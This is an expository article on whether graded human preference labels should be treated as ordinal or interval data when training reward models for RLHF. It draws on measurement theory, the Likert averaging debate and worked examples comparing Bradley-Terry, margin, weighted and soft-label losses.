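# Ordinal and interval treatment of human preference ratings in reward model training

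## Rating scales and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's judgments of its responses. Annotators, usually paid workers, read responses to a prompt and label them. Developers use the labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to give each response a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Developers need human labels as a proxy for preferences they cannot specify exactly, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

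An annotator typically picks from a short ordered list, such as "slightly better", "better" and "much better". According to *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025), preference datasets for language models use scales of 3 to 19 points. For training, developers often number the labels 1, 2, 3 and so on. An ordinal treatment uses only the order of these numbers. An interval treatment also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. Psychologists and statisticians have argued for decades over which treatment suits survey answers, and anyone who trains a reward model on graded labels faces the same choice.

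### One pair of responses, two kinds of label

For two NVIDIA datasets, annotators labelled the same pairs of responses in both of the usual ways. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of single responses, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) later added comparisons between the two responses to each prompt. The annotators' instructions include an example with the prompt "Discuss the benefits of renewable energy sources." Response A covers solar and wind power, contrasts them with fossil fuels that run out, and says that cleaner air and water improve public health. Response B adds hydropower and lists the benefits as lower greenhouse gas emissions, less reliance on fossil fuels and the conservation of resources for future generations. Both are a few sentences long and neither contains an obvious mistake.

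An absolute rating is a label that an annotator gives to one response by itself. For helpfulness, the HelpSteer2 labels run roughly as follows:

- 4: extremely helpful, and fully in the spirit of the request
- 3: mostly helpful, with some room for improvement
- 2: partly helpful, but off the overall goal in some way
- 1: borderline unhelpful, though still usable in a small way
- 0: not useful at all

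Suppose, purely for illustration, that an annotator gives A a 4 and B a 3.

A graded comparison is a label saying which of two responses is better and by how much. HelpSteer2-Preference has six of these, three in favour of each response, plus a separate option for pairs in which neither response is valid. Wang and colleagues left out a label for ties to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice. The renewable-energy pair is labelled "better" in favour of A, on the ground that A has extra information about the transition to renewables. The dataset codes this label as −2 because it uses negative numbers when the first response is preferred. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses positive numbers for that case, and 0 for pairs that the annotator finds about equal or cannot decide between. The formulas below follow this second numbering, so the label becomes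 +2.

The instructions also define the three strengths, largely by the kind of fault involved. Annotators may choose "slightly better" only if the responses are equally correct, follow the prompt equally well, and differ only in minor matters of clarity, format or taste. "Better" covers, among other cases, a response that is clearly better than one that is still appropriate. "Much better" applies when only one response is correct or only one follows all the prompt's instructions, and also when the two differ greatly in readability.

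The two kinds of label agree closely but are not interchangeable. Across the dataset, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the comparison and the difference in the two helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. A five-label scale is coarse, so two responses that both deserve a 3 may differ in ways that a direct comparison shows. The ratings and comparisons also don't share a unit. In the example, the ratings differ by 1 and the comparison is +2, and neither set of instructions gives a way to convert one into the other.

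### Likert-style items and Likert's summed scale

AI researchers often call labels of both kinds "Likert scales", after the psychologist Rensis Likert. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, applies the term to graded comparisons, including a 5-point version with a tie in the middle and an 8-point version without one. Likert's own instrument was a questionnaire about one subject, such as war. In *A Simple and Reliable Method of Scoring the Thurstone Attitude Scales* (1934), Likert, Roslow and Murphy asked students how far they agreed with a series of statements, usually 18 to 22. Each answer earned 1 to 5 points, with 5 for the extreme counted as most favourable, and a student's score was the sum over all the statements.

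Likert and colleagues also used the sum to check each statement. They took roughly the highest- and lowest-scoring quarters of each group and compared their answers to each one. If the two quarters answered a statement in much the same way, it did not belong in the scale.

A Likert-style item is a single question that a person answers by choosing from a few ordered labels. Training data for reward models consist of answers to such items. In HelpSteer2, annotators rate every response on five attributes (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), but these are separate questions rather than five versions of one. Verbosity, for instance, has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, and the reward model predicts each attribute separately. Several annotators rate each response, but they all answer the same items. The nearest thing to a summed scale is UltraFeedback, a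 dataset in which the language model GPT-4 rated responses on four attributes. Wang and colleagues report that other researchers later averaged the four ratings to determine which response was preferred. Outside such cases, a statistical result about sums of twenty items does not automatically apply to a training label.

### Four types of scale

The terms "ordinal scale" and "interval scale" come from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules. He classified scales by whether they still serve their purpose when their numbers are replaced with others. The more replacements a scale allows, the less information its numbers carry.

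| Scale | What may replace a number x | What the numbers convey | Stevens's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one substitute | Which things belong to the same class | Numbers on football players |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function of x | Order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | ax + b, with a positive | Order and the relative size of differences | Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature |
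| Ratio | ax, with a positive | All of these, and ratios measured from a true zero | Length, weight |

Temperature illustrates the difference between the last two rows. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals a rise from 20 to 30, and the two rises are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero point is a convention and the ratio between the readings changes with the unit.

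The same test applies to the helpfulness labels. Replacing 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 adds a constant, which both ordinal and interval scales allow. Replacing them with 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 keeps the order but makes the last step seven times as large as the others. This leaves the information unchanged if the labels form an ordinal scale, but on an interval scale it is an error because it misstates how far "extremely helpful" lies above "mostly helpful". Stevens used the test to decide which statistics suit which data, allowing medians on ordinal scales but means only on interval or stronger scales. Statisticians disagree about how binding such rules should be, and Velleman and Wilkinson criticize them in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*.

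### The reward model and its two basic losses

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers add a layer that converts the model's internal representation at the end of a response into a number, the reward r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the rewards fit the labels.

For absolute ratings the usual loss is the squared error. If s is the number attached to the rating, then

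L = (r(x, y) − s)²

Suppose a partly trained model gives A a reward of 3.4 and B a reward of 3.1. With ratings of 4 and 3, the losses are 0.36 and 0.01, so training mainly raises A's reward. Because the numbers attached to the labels are the targets, recoding the top label from 4 to 10 would increase the loss for A to 43.56, and training would raise A's reward far above the old range. Wang and colleagues used this loss for HelpSteer2, where the targets can also be fractions because each combines the labels of several annotators.

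Comparisons call for a different loss, because an annotator who prefers A to B has not given either response a number. The standard solution is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let d be the reward difference, r(x, A) − r(x, B). The model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Equal rewards give each response a probability of one half. A difference of 1 gives A a probability of 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives it 0.88. Put another way, each additional unit of d multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 2.7. The binary Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice the annotator actually made:

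L = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

If the rewards are 3.4 for response A and 3.1 for response B, and the annotator preferred A, the difference is 0.3 and the loss is about 0.55. If the annotator had preferred B, the loss would have been about 0.85. Training lowers the loss by raising the reward of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

This formula does not include the strength of the preference. The label +2 for the renewable-energy pair is treated as "A preferred", just as +1 or +3 would be. According to Lambert, almost everyone in practice reduces comparisons to a chosen and a rejected response, although other losses keep the strength through margins, weights or learned cut points.

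The two losses also produce different kinds of reward. A squared-error reward approximates a rating, so a score near 3 means "mostly helpful" whatever the prompt, while a Bradley-Terry reward is meaningful only relative to the reward of another response to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues point out that adding any function of the prompt to every reward doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, because the added term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Bradley-Terry rewards therefore have no natural range. On RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, the best Bradley-Terry model in HelpSteer2-Preference gave scores from −33.50 to 2.65.

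### How rewards steer fine-tuning

Once the reward model is ready, the annotators' labels drop out and the rewards take their place. The language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes responses with high scores more probable and those with low scores less so. This repeats many times. Left to itself the procedure could carry the language model a long way from where it started, towards any text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a term that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The aim is to maximise the average of

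r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

over the prompts and over the responses that the new model writes. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the new model gives to response y, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and the weight β sets the price of moving away.

In REINFORCE, a simple version of the algorithm, the size of a reward affects the update, not just its rank. Wang and colleagues used REINFORCE to fine-tune a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, sampling four responses per prompt and comparing each response's reward with the average of the other three. Suppose the four rewards are 3, 2, 2 and 1, and ignore the penalty. The first response is 1.33 above the average of the others, so the update makes it more probable. The two middle responses equal the average of the others, and the last is 1.33 below it. If the first reward were 6 instead of 3, the ranking would be the same,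 but the first response would be 4.33 above the average of the others. The two middle responses would each be 1 below it, so the update would make them less probable. Adding a constant to all four rewards would not change any of these differences. In the experiment, with β at 0.01, the model's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark judged by another language model, rose from 55.7 to 85.0.

Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of training a separate reward model. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model itself and implicitly defines the reward by how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values.

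### Equal steps and a real zero

Human labels form an interval scale only if equal steps between their numerical codes represent equal differences in the quality being judged. For absolute ratings, the improvement from "borderline unhelpful" to "partly helpful" must be as large as that from "mostly helpful" to "extremely helpful". For graded comparisons, "much better" must exceed "better" by as much as "better" exceeds "slightly better". On a comparison scale without a tie, the neighbouring codes −1 and +1 are two units apart, while all other neighbours are one unit apart.

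Whether the middle label is a true zero matters more for graded comparisons than for absolute ratings. An interval scale does not need a true zero, and for absolute ratings the location of zero often makes no practical difference. Coding helpfulness from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, for example, shifts every target by the same amount. The middle helpfulness label also describes a response that partly misses the goal, so it is not really a neutral point between good and bad. In a graded comparison, swapping the two responses should reverse the sign of the label, and under the Bradley-Terry model a reward difference of 0 means that the two responses are equally likely to win. Treating "about equal" as 0 therefore assumes that annotators choose this label when, and only when, the reward difference is close to 0.

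The answers may differ between helpfulness ratings and pairwise comparisons. An annotator could space the ratings very unevenly but still use zero on the comparison scale to mean equal quality. An annotator could also space the ratings evenly but choose "about equal" mostly out of uncertainty.

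## The dispute over averaging Likert data

The dispute over averaging ordered labels goes back to the 1940s. Much of it persists because the two sides are answering different questions, only some of which arise when a developer trains a reward model.

### Stevens's rule and the football numbers

Stevens objected to means on ordinal scales because recoding the labels can change the result of a comparison. Suppose four annotators rate two responses for helpfulness, giving response C 2 every time and response D 1, 1, 1 and 4. The means are 2 and 1.75, so C ranks higher. Squaring every label keeps the labels in order but changes the means to 4 and 4.75, so D ranks higher. C has the higher median both times. If the labels carry only order, the original numbers are no more valid than their squares, and neither ranking by means is a finding about the responses. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009),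 in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, make the same point with a school test on which boys significantly outperform girls on the original scores but not on the squared scores.

Stevens conceded that most of the scales psychologists used widely and effectively were ordinal, that averaging data from them often led to fruitful results, and that outlawing the practice would probably serve no good purpose. But he warned that means on an ordinal scale are in error to the extent that the steps are unequal. On this view, the important question is how uneven the steps are, since slightly uneven steps cause only slight error.

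Frederic Lord, who worked at the Educational Testing Service, answered with a parable. In *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953), Lord describes a retired professor who sells two-digit cloth numbers from a vending machine. Football players wear them so that spectators can tell who is who, so the numbers form a nominal scale and do not even carry order. The freshman team complains that its 1,600 numbers are suspiciously low. A statistician averages all the numbers that went into the machine and gets 54.3, with a standard deviation of 16. The freshmen's mean is 50.3. The statistician then computes

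(54.3 − 50.3) / 16 × √1600 = 10

An inequality that holds for any distribution puts the probability of a gap this large below 1 in 100, so someone has probably tampered with the machine. The professor protests that nobody can add football numbers. The statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". To check, the professor draws more than a billion random samples of 1,600, and only two have means further from 54.3 than the freshmen's.

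Critics of Stevens's rule have cited the story ever since as a counterexample, because a calculation it forbids led to a sensible conclusion. Zand Scholten and Borsboom reply that the conclusion is about the machine, not about the freshmen as footballers. The mean is a reasonable measure of how strongly the machine favours low numbers, and they argue that this bias lies on an interval scale.

The same distinction applies to ratings of AI responses. If two chatbots receive significantly different mean helpfulness labels, their labels probably come from different distributions. That inference requires no assumption about the spacing between labels, but a claim about how much more helpful one chatbot is does. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) makes a similar distinction, arguing that statistical tests rarely assume anything about the level of measurement itself, although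 the level can affect whether their other assumptions are plausible. Researchers may therefore do better to examine those assumptions than to follow Stevens's list of permitted statistics.

### Tests, sums and single items

The dispute resurfaced in medical education, where students often rate their courses on five-label items. In *Likert Scales*, Jamieson (2004) observed that textbooks advised against averaging such answers but that researchers routinely did so in published work, generally without defending the choice. She recommended medians, modes and rank-based tests instead. Adapting a line from other critics, she wrote that "the average of 'fair' and 'good' is not 'fair-and-a-half'". She also passed on the advice that anyone who treats a score of 3 as an interval measurement should be able to answer the question "3 what?" That question is hard to answer for a helpfulness rating, which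 has no obvious unit.

Carifio and Perla (2008), in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*, replied in the same journal that empirical studies had long since settled the dispute in favour of averaging. Geoff Norman, a specialist in medical education research, reached a similar conclusion in 2010. Readers of this defence can easily confuse its claims about significance tests, sums of many items, and single items, each of which has different evidence behind it.

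The claim about tests is that they are robust, meaning that they give roughly correct answers even when the data violate their assumptions. Carifio and Perla cite simulations in which the F-test, a standard test for differences between the means of several groups, held up well against most violations. The exception was unequal variances, which biased the result only when they were extreme. Norman drew on studies going back to the 1930s. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* (Sullivan and Artino, 2013) reports that he used real and simulated data to argue that tests of means usually give answers acceptably close to the truth, and are generally more robust than the rank-based alternatives. A later simulation study, *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, also favours tests of means. It found only a modest loss of power (the chance of detecting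 a real difference) compared with continuous measurements, and suggests samples about 25 percent larger to compensate.

None of this bears directly on reward training, which involves no significance test. The rewards need to reflect the quality of the responses, and a test can be reliable about a difference in mean labels even if those means misrepresent the difference in quality.

Carifio and Perla argue that adding up the answers to many items produces something close to an interval scale. They compare items to atoms and the full scale to a molecule, which has properties that its atoms lack. Their rule of thumb is at least eight reasonably related items. As evidence that such sums behave like interval data, they cite earlier studies, including two that Carifio published in the 1970s. Training labels usually come from single items, so this defence rarely applies to them.

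Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, explain why adding one person's answers to several items is easier to justify than adding several people's answers to one item. When the items share the same labels, it is at least plausible that one person spaces the labels the same way throughout, whereas different people may see different distances between "agree" and "strongly agree". Developers add across people when they average several annotators' ratings of one response, so this averaging is not a substitute for having one annotator answer several questions.

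The remaining claim is that a single item is itself an interval scale. Squared-error training on absolute ratings needs this claim to be true if equal differences in reward are to represent equal differences in quality, but it has the least support. Carifio and Perla do not defend it, and they think researchers should only very rarely analyse a single item at all. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) review the dispute for human-computer interaction and find that researchers on both sides largely agree that methods that assume equal steps do not suit individual items.

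### How an average can reverse an order

When the steps between labels are unequal, averages can misstate the size of a difference. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, showed that averages can also get its direction wrong, which is more serious. They first looked at articles that mentioned "Likert" in three leading psychology journals. Every article that analysed ordinal data had treated the labels as interval numbers. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching notes, gives the number of articles as 68.

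To show what can go wrong, Liddell and Kruschke compared groups whose true means they had fixed in advance, using the ordered-probit model. This model treats an annotator's impression of a response as a point on a continuous scale that nobody observes. Impressions of the same response vary, and the model gives them a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Thresholds cut the scale into one interval per label. On the helpfulness scale from 0 to 4 there are four thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄. An impression below τ₁ produces the label 0, one between τ₁ and τ₂ produces 1, and so on. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then

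P(label is k or higher) = Φ((μ − τₖ)/σ)

The mean label is the sum of these probabilities over the four thresholds, because each label equals the number of thresholds the impression has passed.

In this invented example, the thresholds are 1, 2, 3 and 6, so "mostly helpful" (label 3) covers a band three times as wide as those of the labels just below it. Annotators have similar impressions of one response, the steady one. The other, divisive response has a higher mean impression, but annotators differ much more about it.

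| Response | μ | σ | Label 0 | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 | Mean label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4.0 | 1 | 0% | 2% | 14% | 82% | 2% | 2.84 |
| Divisive | 4.5 | 3 | 12% | 8% | 11% | 38% | 31% | 2.68 |

For the steady response, the four probabilities are 0.999, 0.977, 0.841 and 0.023, which sum to 2.84. For the divisive response, they are 0.878, 0.798, 0.691 and 0.309, which sum to 2.68, so it gets a lower mean label even though it makes a better impression on average.

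The typical impression of both responses falls in the wide band for label 3. An annotator who likes a response much more than most do can raise its label by only one, and only if their impression exceeds 6. An annotator who likes it much less can lower its label by as much as three, because the thresholds at 3, 2 and 1 are close together. Unusually low impressions therefore reduce the divisive response's average label more than unusually high ones raise it.

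Unequal thresholds alone cannot produce this reversal. If both responses had a standard deviation of 1, the divisive response would have the higher mean label, at 2.99. When two responses share the same thresholds and spread, a higher μ raises every term in the sum, so the response with the higher mean impression always gets the higher mean label. Uneven thresholds then distort the size of the gap but not its sign. When the spreads differ, the order can be wrong even if the thresholds are equally spaced. Thresholds at 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give mean labels of 3.32 and 2.93, still in the wrong order, because no annotator can go above the top label.

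The same set-up can produce two further errors. If both responses had a mean impression of 4 but kept their different spreads, their mean labels would be 2.84 and 2.47, which is a false alarm because the mean impressions are equal. If the divisive response instead had a mean impression of about 4.9, both mean labels would be 2.84, and a real difference in mean impression would go unnoticed.

Liddell and Kruschke demonstrated false alarms, misses and reversals of this kind, and also found them in tests of interactions between experimental factors and in regression trends. Contrary to Carifio and Perla, they found that averaging several ordinal measurements did not reduce the problem. There is also no sure way to detect the errors from an analysis that treats the labels as interval numbers. In one of their examples with real data, a t test on star ratings ranks one film above another, while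 the ordered-probit model reverses the order.

This argument applies to reward training. A response's mean label is the reward that minimises average squared error, so with enough ratings, a sufficiently flexible reward model would give the steady response about 2.84 and the divisive one about 2.68. Recruiting more annotators would not change the order.

### The defenders' reply and the limits of ordinal models

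Defenders of averaging can answer that showing a reversal is possible does not show how often it happens. Zand Scholten and Borsboom credit a 1966 paper by Baker, Hardyck and Petrinovich with the argument that the forbidden statistics rarely give different results from the permitted ones in practice. The mathematics above supports this argument for the order of two means when the spreads are similar. But the defenders' own evidence is weakest where reversals occur, because Carifio and Perla name unequal variances as the exception to the F-test's robustness. The danger of averaging for a reward model therefore depends on how much annotators' disagreement varies from one response to another.

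Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, offer a way to tell when the spacing of the labels can affect which group has the higher mean. They imagine asking 100 Marines and 100 college students how often they feel sad. In one version of the data, 30, 55, 75 and 90 percent of the Marines answer at or below "never", "rarely", "sometimes" and "often", compared with 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the students. The Marines' percentage is higher at every step, a relation known as stochastic dominance, so the students have the higher mean sadness under any numbering that keeps the labels in order.

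In the other version, 40 Marines answer "never" and 30 answer "always", while 5 students answer "never" and 20 answer "always". Numbering the labels 1 to 5 gives means of 2.75 for the Marines and 3.62 for the students. If "always" counted as 20 instead of 5, the means would be 7.25 and 6.62, and the Marines would appear sadder. Schnuerch and colleagues conclude that comparing averages is not meaningful here. They make the same criticism of rank-based tests, which also reduce each group to a single central tendency.

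The steady and divisive responses fail the dominance check too. The divisive response has more labels of 2 or lower (31 percent, against 16 percent for the steady one) but fewer labels of 3 or lower (69 percent against 98). The ordered-probit model can still rank the divisive response higher, because it assumes that impressions follow a normal distribution and compares their means. Schnuerch and colleagues point out that dominance does not depend on which distribution the analyst assumes, whereas a constant shift between two groups does. An ordinal model therefore replaces the assumption of equal steps with an assumption about how impressions are distributed. Ordinal statistics also cannot settle whether a developer should judge responses by their mean impression or prefer the steady response because only a few annotators find it unhelpful.

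### Ratings in language and interface research

Researchers who evaluate language systems have mostly averaged ratings without comment. Amidei and colleagues examined 135 papers from a decade of conferences on natural language generation. Of these, 85 used rating scales or scales labeled as Likert scales, and 68 of the 85 (80 percent) treated the answers as interval data. Those 68 were 37 of the 48 papers with rating scales and 31 of the 37 (84 percent) with Likert scales. Later authors quote the 84 percent figure, which covers only the Likert papers. Only 3 of the 68 papers justified the interval treatment, and only one paper in the survey combined the items of a Likert scale, as Likert intended.

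Amidei and colleagues inferred how each paper treated its ratings from its statistics, counting parametric methods, which assume a particular family of distributions, as interval and nonparametric methods as ordinal. Syiem and Velloso show that this shortcut can fail. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is nonparametric, but it subtracts one rating from another for each participant and then ranks the differences. Ranking a change from 1 to 2 against a change from 3 to 5 requires comparing the sizes of the steps between labels. Developers face the same problem if they subtract one absolute rating from another to measure the strength of a preference.

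Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from the 2024 meeting of CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. Researchers in those papers had used 362 nonparametric tests and 165 parametric ones. All of the parametric tests and 154 of the nonparametric ones relied on distances between labels, which ordinal data do not support. Together these were 319 of the 527 tests, or about 61 percent. Only ten analyses used cumulative link models, which Syiem and Velloso recommend and which include ordered probit and ordered logit.

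They defend these models by arguing that ordinary averages assume too much about the labels, while many rank-based tests use too little of the information in them. A cumulative link model instead estimates the thresholds from the data. If 10 percent of participants choose the lowest label, the first threshold lies at −1.28 on a standard normal scale, because 10 percent of the distribution falls below that point. If another 15 percent choose the next label, the second threshold lies at −0.67. The software estimates the thresholds together with the effects under study, and a mixed version also allows for differences between participants. In Syiem and Velloso's example, a new software feature shifts the mean impression but leaves its spread unchanged. A model with that restriction cannot represent the steady and divisive responses above. To correct a reversal, the analyst has to let the spread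 vary as well.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, measured how much statistical power researchers lose when they treat human ratings of generated text as interval data. They fitted ordered-probit models to existing ratings, mostly on six-label scales, to obtain realistic thresholds and realistic variation between raters and between texts. They then used these models to simulate studies comparing two systems, with 3 or 10 ratings per text and 50, 100 or 500 texts per system. The true difference between the systems ranged from a quarter of the average distance between neighbouring thresholds to the full distance. For each combination, they simulated 100 studies, analysed each study with a linear and an ordinal model, and counted how often each analysis found the difference at the 5 percent significance level.

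The ordinal model had more power throughout, especially when the difference was small or the ratings varied widely. With 50 texts it had about as much power as the linear model with 100. Small differences are common in this field. In the real datasets, 9 of 12 estimated differences between systems were less than three quarters of the average distance between thresholds. Unless the variation was low, researchers would need the ordinal model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size with 100 texts and 3 ratings per text.

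These results probably show the ordinal model at its best, because Howcroft and Rieser generated the ratings from the same kind of model, which real annotators may not fit as well. The gain is also in detecting differences between finished systems, so it applies more directly to human evaluation of a fine-tuned model than to training the reward model behind it. Howcroft and Rieser also recommend giving raters more detailed instructions, which can help whichever statistical model is used. When researchers did this while collecting new ratings for texts from an earlier study, the raters agreed more closely with one another, and less noise in the ratings makes small differences easier to detect.

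## What each training loss assumes about the spacing of labels

Developers who train a reward model on graded comparisons must decide how differently "much better" and "slightly better" should affect the reward difference d. Some assign fixed numbers to the labels and use them as targets, margins, weights or probabilities. Others estimate the cut points between the labels during training. This choice can determine which of two responses gets the higher reward.

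In the formulas below, S(t) is the Bradley-Terry curve 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), so A wins with probability S(d) and B with probability S(−d).

### One strong vote against two weak ones

Suppose three annotators compare responses A and B. One finds A much better (+3) and the other two find B slightly better (−1). If each label is a separate training example and the reward model is flexible enough to give this pair any value of d, the best-fitting d minimises the sum of the three losses. In practice, developers often combine or filter labels first. Wang and colleagues dropped pairs whose three most similar labels spanned more than two points, which would have removed this pair.

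The binary Bradley-Terry loss for the three labels is

−log S(d) − 2 log S(−d)

The loss is smallest when S(d) equals the share of votes for A, which is one third. The odds are then 1 to 2, so d = log(1/2) = −0.69 and B gets the higher reward, regardless of how strong the labels are.

For any loss in this section, the sign of the best d depends on the slope of each label's loss at d = 0, where the loss falls as d moves towards the response the label favours. Because all these losses are convex in d, the best d is positive exactly when the slope for the +3 label is steeper than the slopes for the two −1 labels combined. A therefore comes out ahead only if the slope for a strong label is more than twice as steep as the slope for a weak one. In the binary loss, every label's slope has size one half, so the response favoured by the majority comes out ahead.

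### Squared error: labels as target differences

The most literal interval treatment uses the signed label z as a target for the reward difference:

L = (d − z)²

The best d is the mean label, (3 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33, so A now gets the higher reward. The developer has assumed that "much better" means three times the reward difference of "slightly better". Recoding +3 as +10 would raise the best d to 2.67.

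The best d depends on how far "slightly better" lies from no preference, as well as on the steps between the strengths. If the developer numbered the strengths 2, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the steps would still be equal, but the best d would be (4 − 2 − 2)/3 = 0.

A squared error penalises reward differences that are too large as well as too small. If an annotator finds A slightly better and the model's reward difference is d = 3, training will pull the two rewards closer together. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes tests of a similar loss in which the target is a margin parameter set by the developer, because the training data record only which response won.

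### Margins

Meta's developers introduced another approach for the chat version of Llama 2. As Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama 2*, they subtracted a margin m from the reward difference inside the binary loss:

L = −log S(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

*Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* adds a margin to the ranking loss to make the reward model separate the scores of clearly different responses more widely. The margin depends on which of four strengths the annotator chose. It is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or unsure. The paper also tests a smaller set of margins, 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

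In both sets, the developers fixed the margins in advance at equal spacing. The loss keeps falling as the reward difference d grows past the margin m, so the margin isn't a target. If every annotator agreed that A was slightly better, no finite d would minimize the loss. The size of the margins also matters because the curve S has a fixed scale, so the two sets produce different rewards despite having the same relative spacing.

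With margins of 3 and 1, the three labels give the loss

−log S(d − 3) − 2 log S(−d − 1)

Setting the slope to zero gives S(3 − d) = 2 S(d + 1), which holds at about d = −1.03. The binary loss balances at d = −0.69, so the margins move d further against A, even though the only strong label favours A. This happens because the size of each label's contribution to the slope can't exceed 1. At d = −0.69, adding the margins raises the strong label's contribution from 0.67 to 0.98, close to its limit, and the two weak labels' combined contribution from 0.67 to 1.15, out of a possible 2.

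No set of non-negative margins could reverse the order here, because at d = 0 the strong label contributes a gradient of magnitude at most 1, and each weak label contributes at least one half. With the smaller set of margins, the best d is about −0.66, which still favours B.

Developers can also derive margins from absolute ratings. The reward model in *UltraFeedback* (2023) uses the absolute difference between the two responses' scores as the margin. In Lambert's example, scores of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. Both calculations assume equal steps between the ratings.

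*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't assign numbers to preference strengths. The training data record which of two preferences is stronger, for example that A beats B by more than C beats D. Training then uses the model's current reward difference between C and D as the margin for A over B. The two pairs can come from different prompts. This method uses only the order of the differences, so the developer assumes nothing about how much stronger one preference is than another.

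### Weights, and labels that developers drop

Wang and colleagues moved the number outside the logarithm in what they call the scaled Bradley-Terry loss:

L = −w log S(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The weight w is 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". One interpretation is that the dataset contains the stronger comparisons several times. In the example, the single vote for A counts as three votes, against two for B. The best fit is S(d) = 3/5, so d = log(3/2) = 0.41 and A scores higher. If the weights were 1.5 and 1 instead, the count would be 1.5 to 2, so d = log(0.75) = −0.29 and B would score higher.

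The best d depends only on the ratio of the weights, so doubling them all leaves it unchanged. Adding 1 to each makes the count 4 against 4, which gives d = 0, even though the differences between the weights are the same. In Stevens's terms, the developer is treating preference strength as a ratio scale, not just an interval scale.

Weights affect the distance between rewards when labels conflict, either on one pair or across similar pairs that the model cannot fit separately. They do not set that distance directly, however. If all three annotators chose the same label, d would grow without limit whether that label was "slightly better" or "much better".

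Wang and colleagues object that a margin can produce a high loss even when the model ranks the pair correctly, which they suggest could lead training away from correct predictions. For a "much better" label and a correct reward difference of 1, the loss is 2.13 with a margin of 3 and 0.94 with a weight of 3. But training updates depend on the slope of the loss, and here the slopes are almost the same size, at 0.88 with the margin and 0.81 with the weight, and both increase the difference. The methods differ much more when the model has the strong preference backwards. At a difference of −3, the size of the slope is about 1.0 with the margin and 2.9 with the weight.

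The weight therefore gives a strong label much more influence when it conflicts with the model, which is harmful if the label is wrong. Wang and colleagues expect annotators to make fewer errors when one response is much better. If so, strong labels should have more influence because they are more reliable, whether or not "much better" means three times the difference in quality.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annotators again chose among four strengths of preference, but Meta trained only on pairs labeled "significantly better" or "better" and treated these two labels alike. Meta had also removed the margin term because, as Lambert reports, its benefit diminished with scale.

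This amounts to weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Any renumbering that keeps the labels in order leaves the training data unchanged, so the method doesn't assume equal steps. It does depend on where the developers set the cutoff. In the three-annotator example, they would discard both votes for B. The only remaining label favours A, so training would push d upwards without limit.

### Soft labels

Developers at Apple turned each strength into a target probability. The loss that Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024) give in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* is

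L = −p log S(d) − (1 − p) log S(−d)

where d is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and p is the target probability that the chosen response wins. For a single label, this loss is smallest when S(d) = p, which means

d = log(p / (1 − p))

The target therefore sets a finite reward difference for each label. Unlike a margin, it also pulls the rewards together when they are further apart than that difference.

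| Label | Target probability | Implied reward difference | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.48 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.64 |
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.21 |

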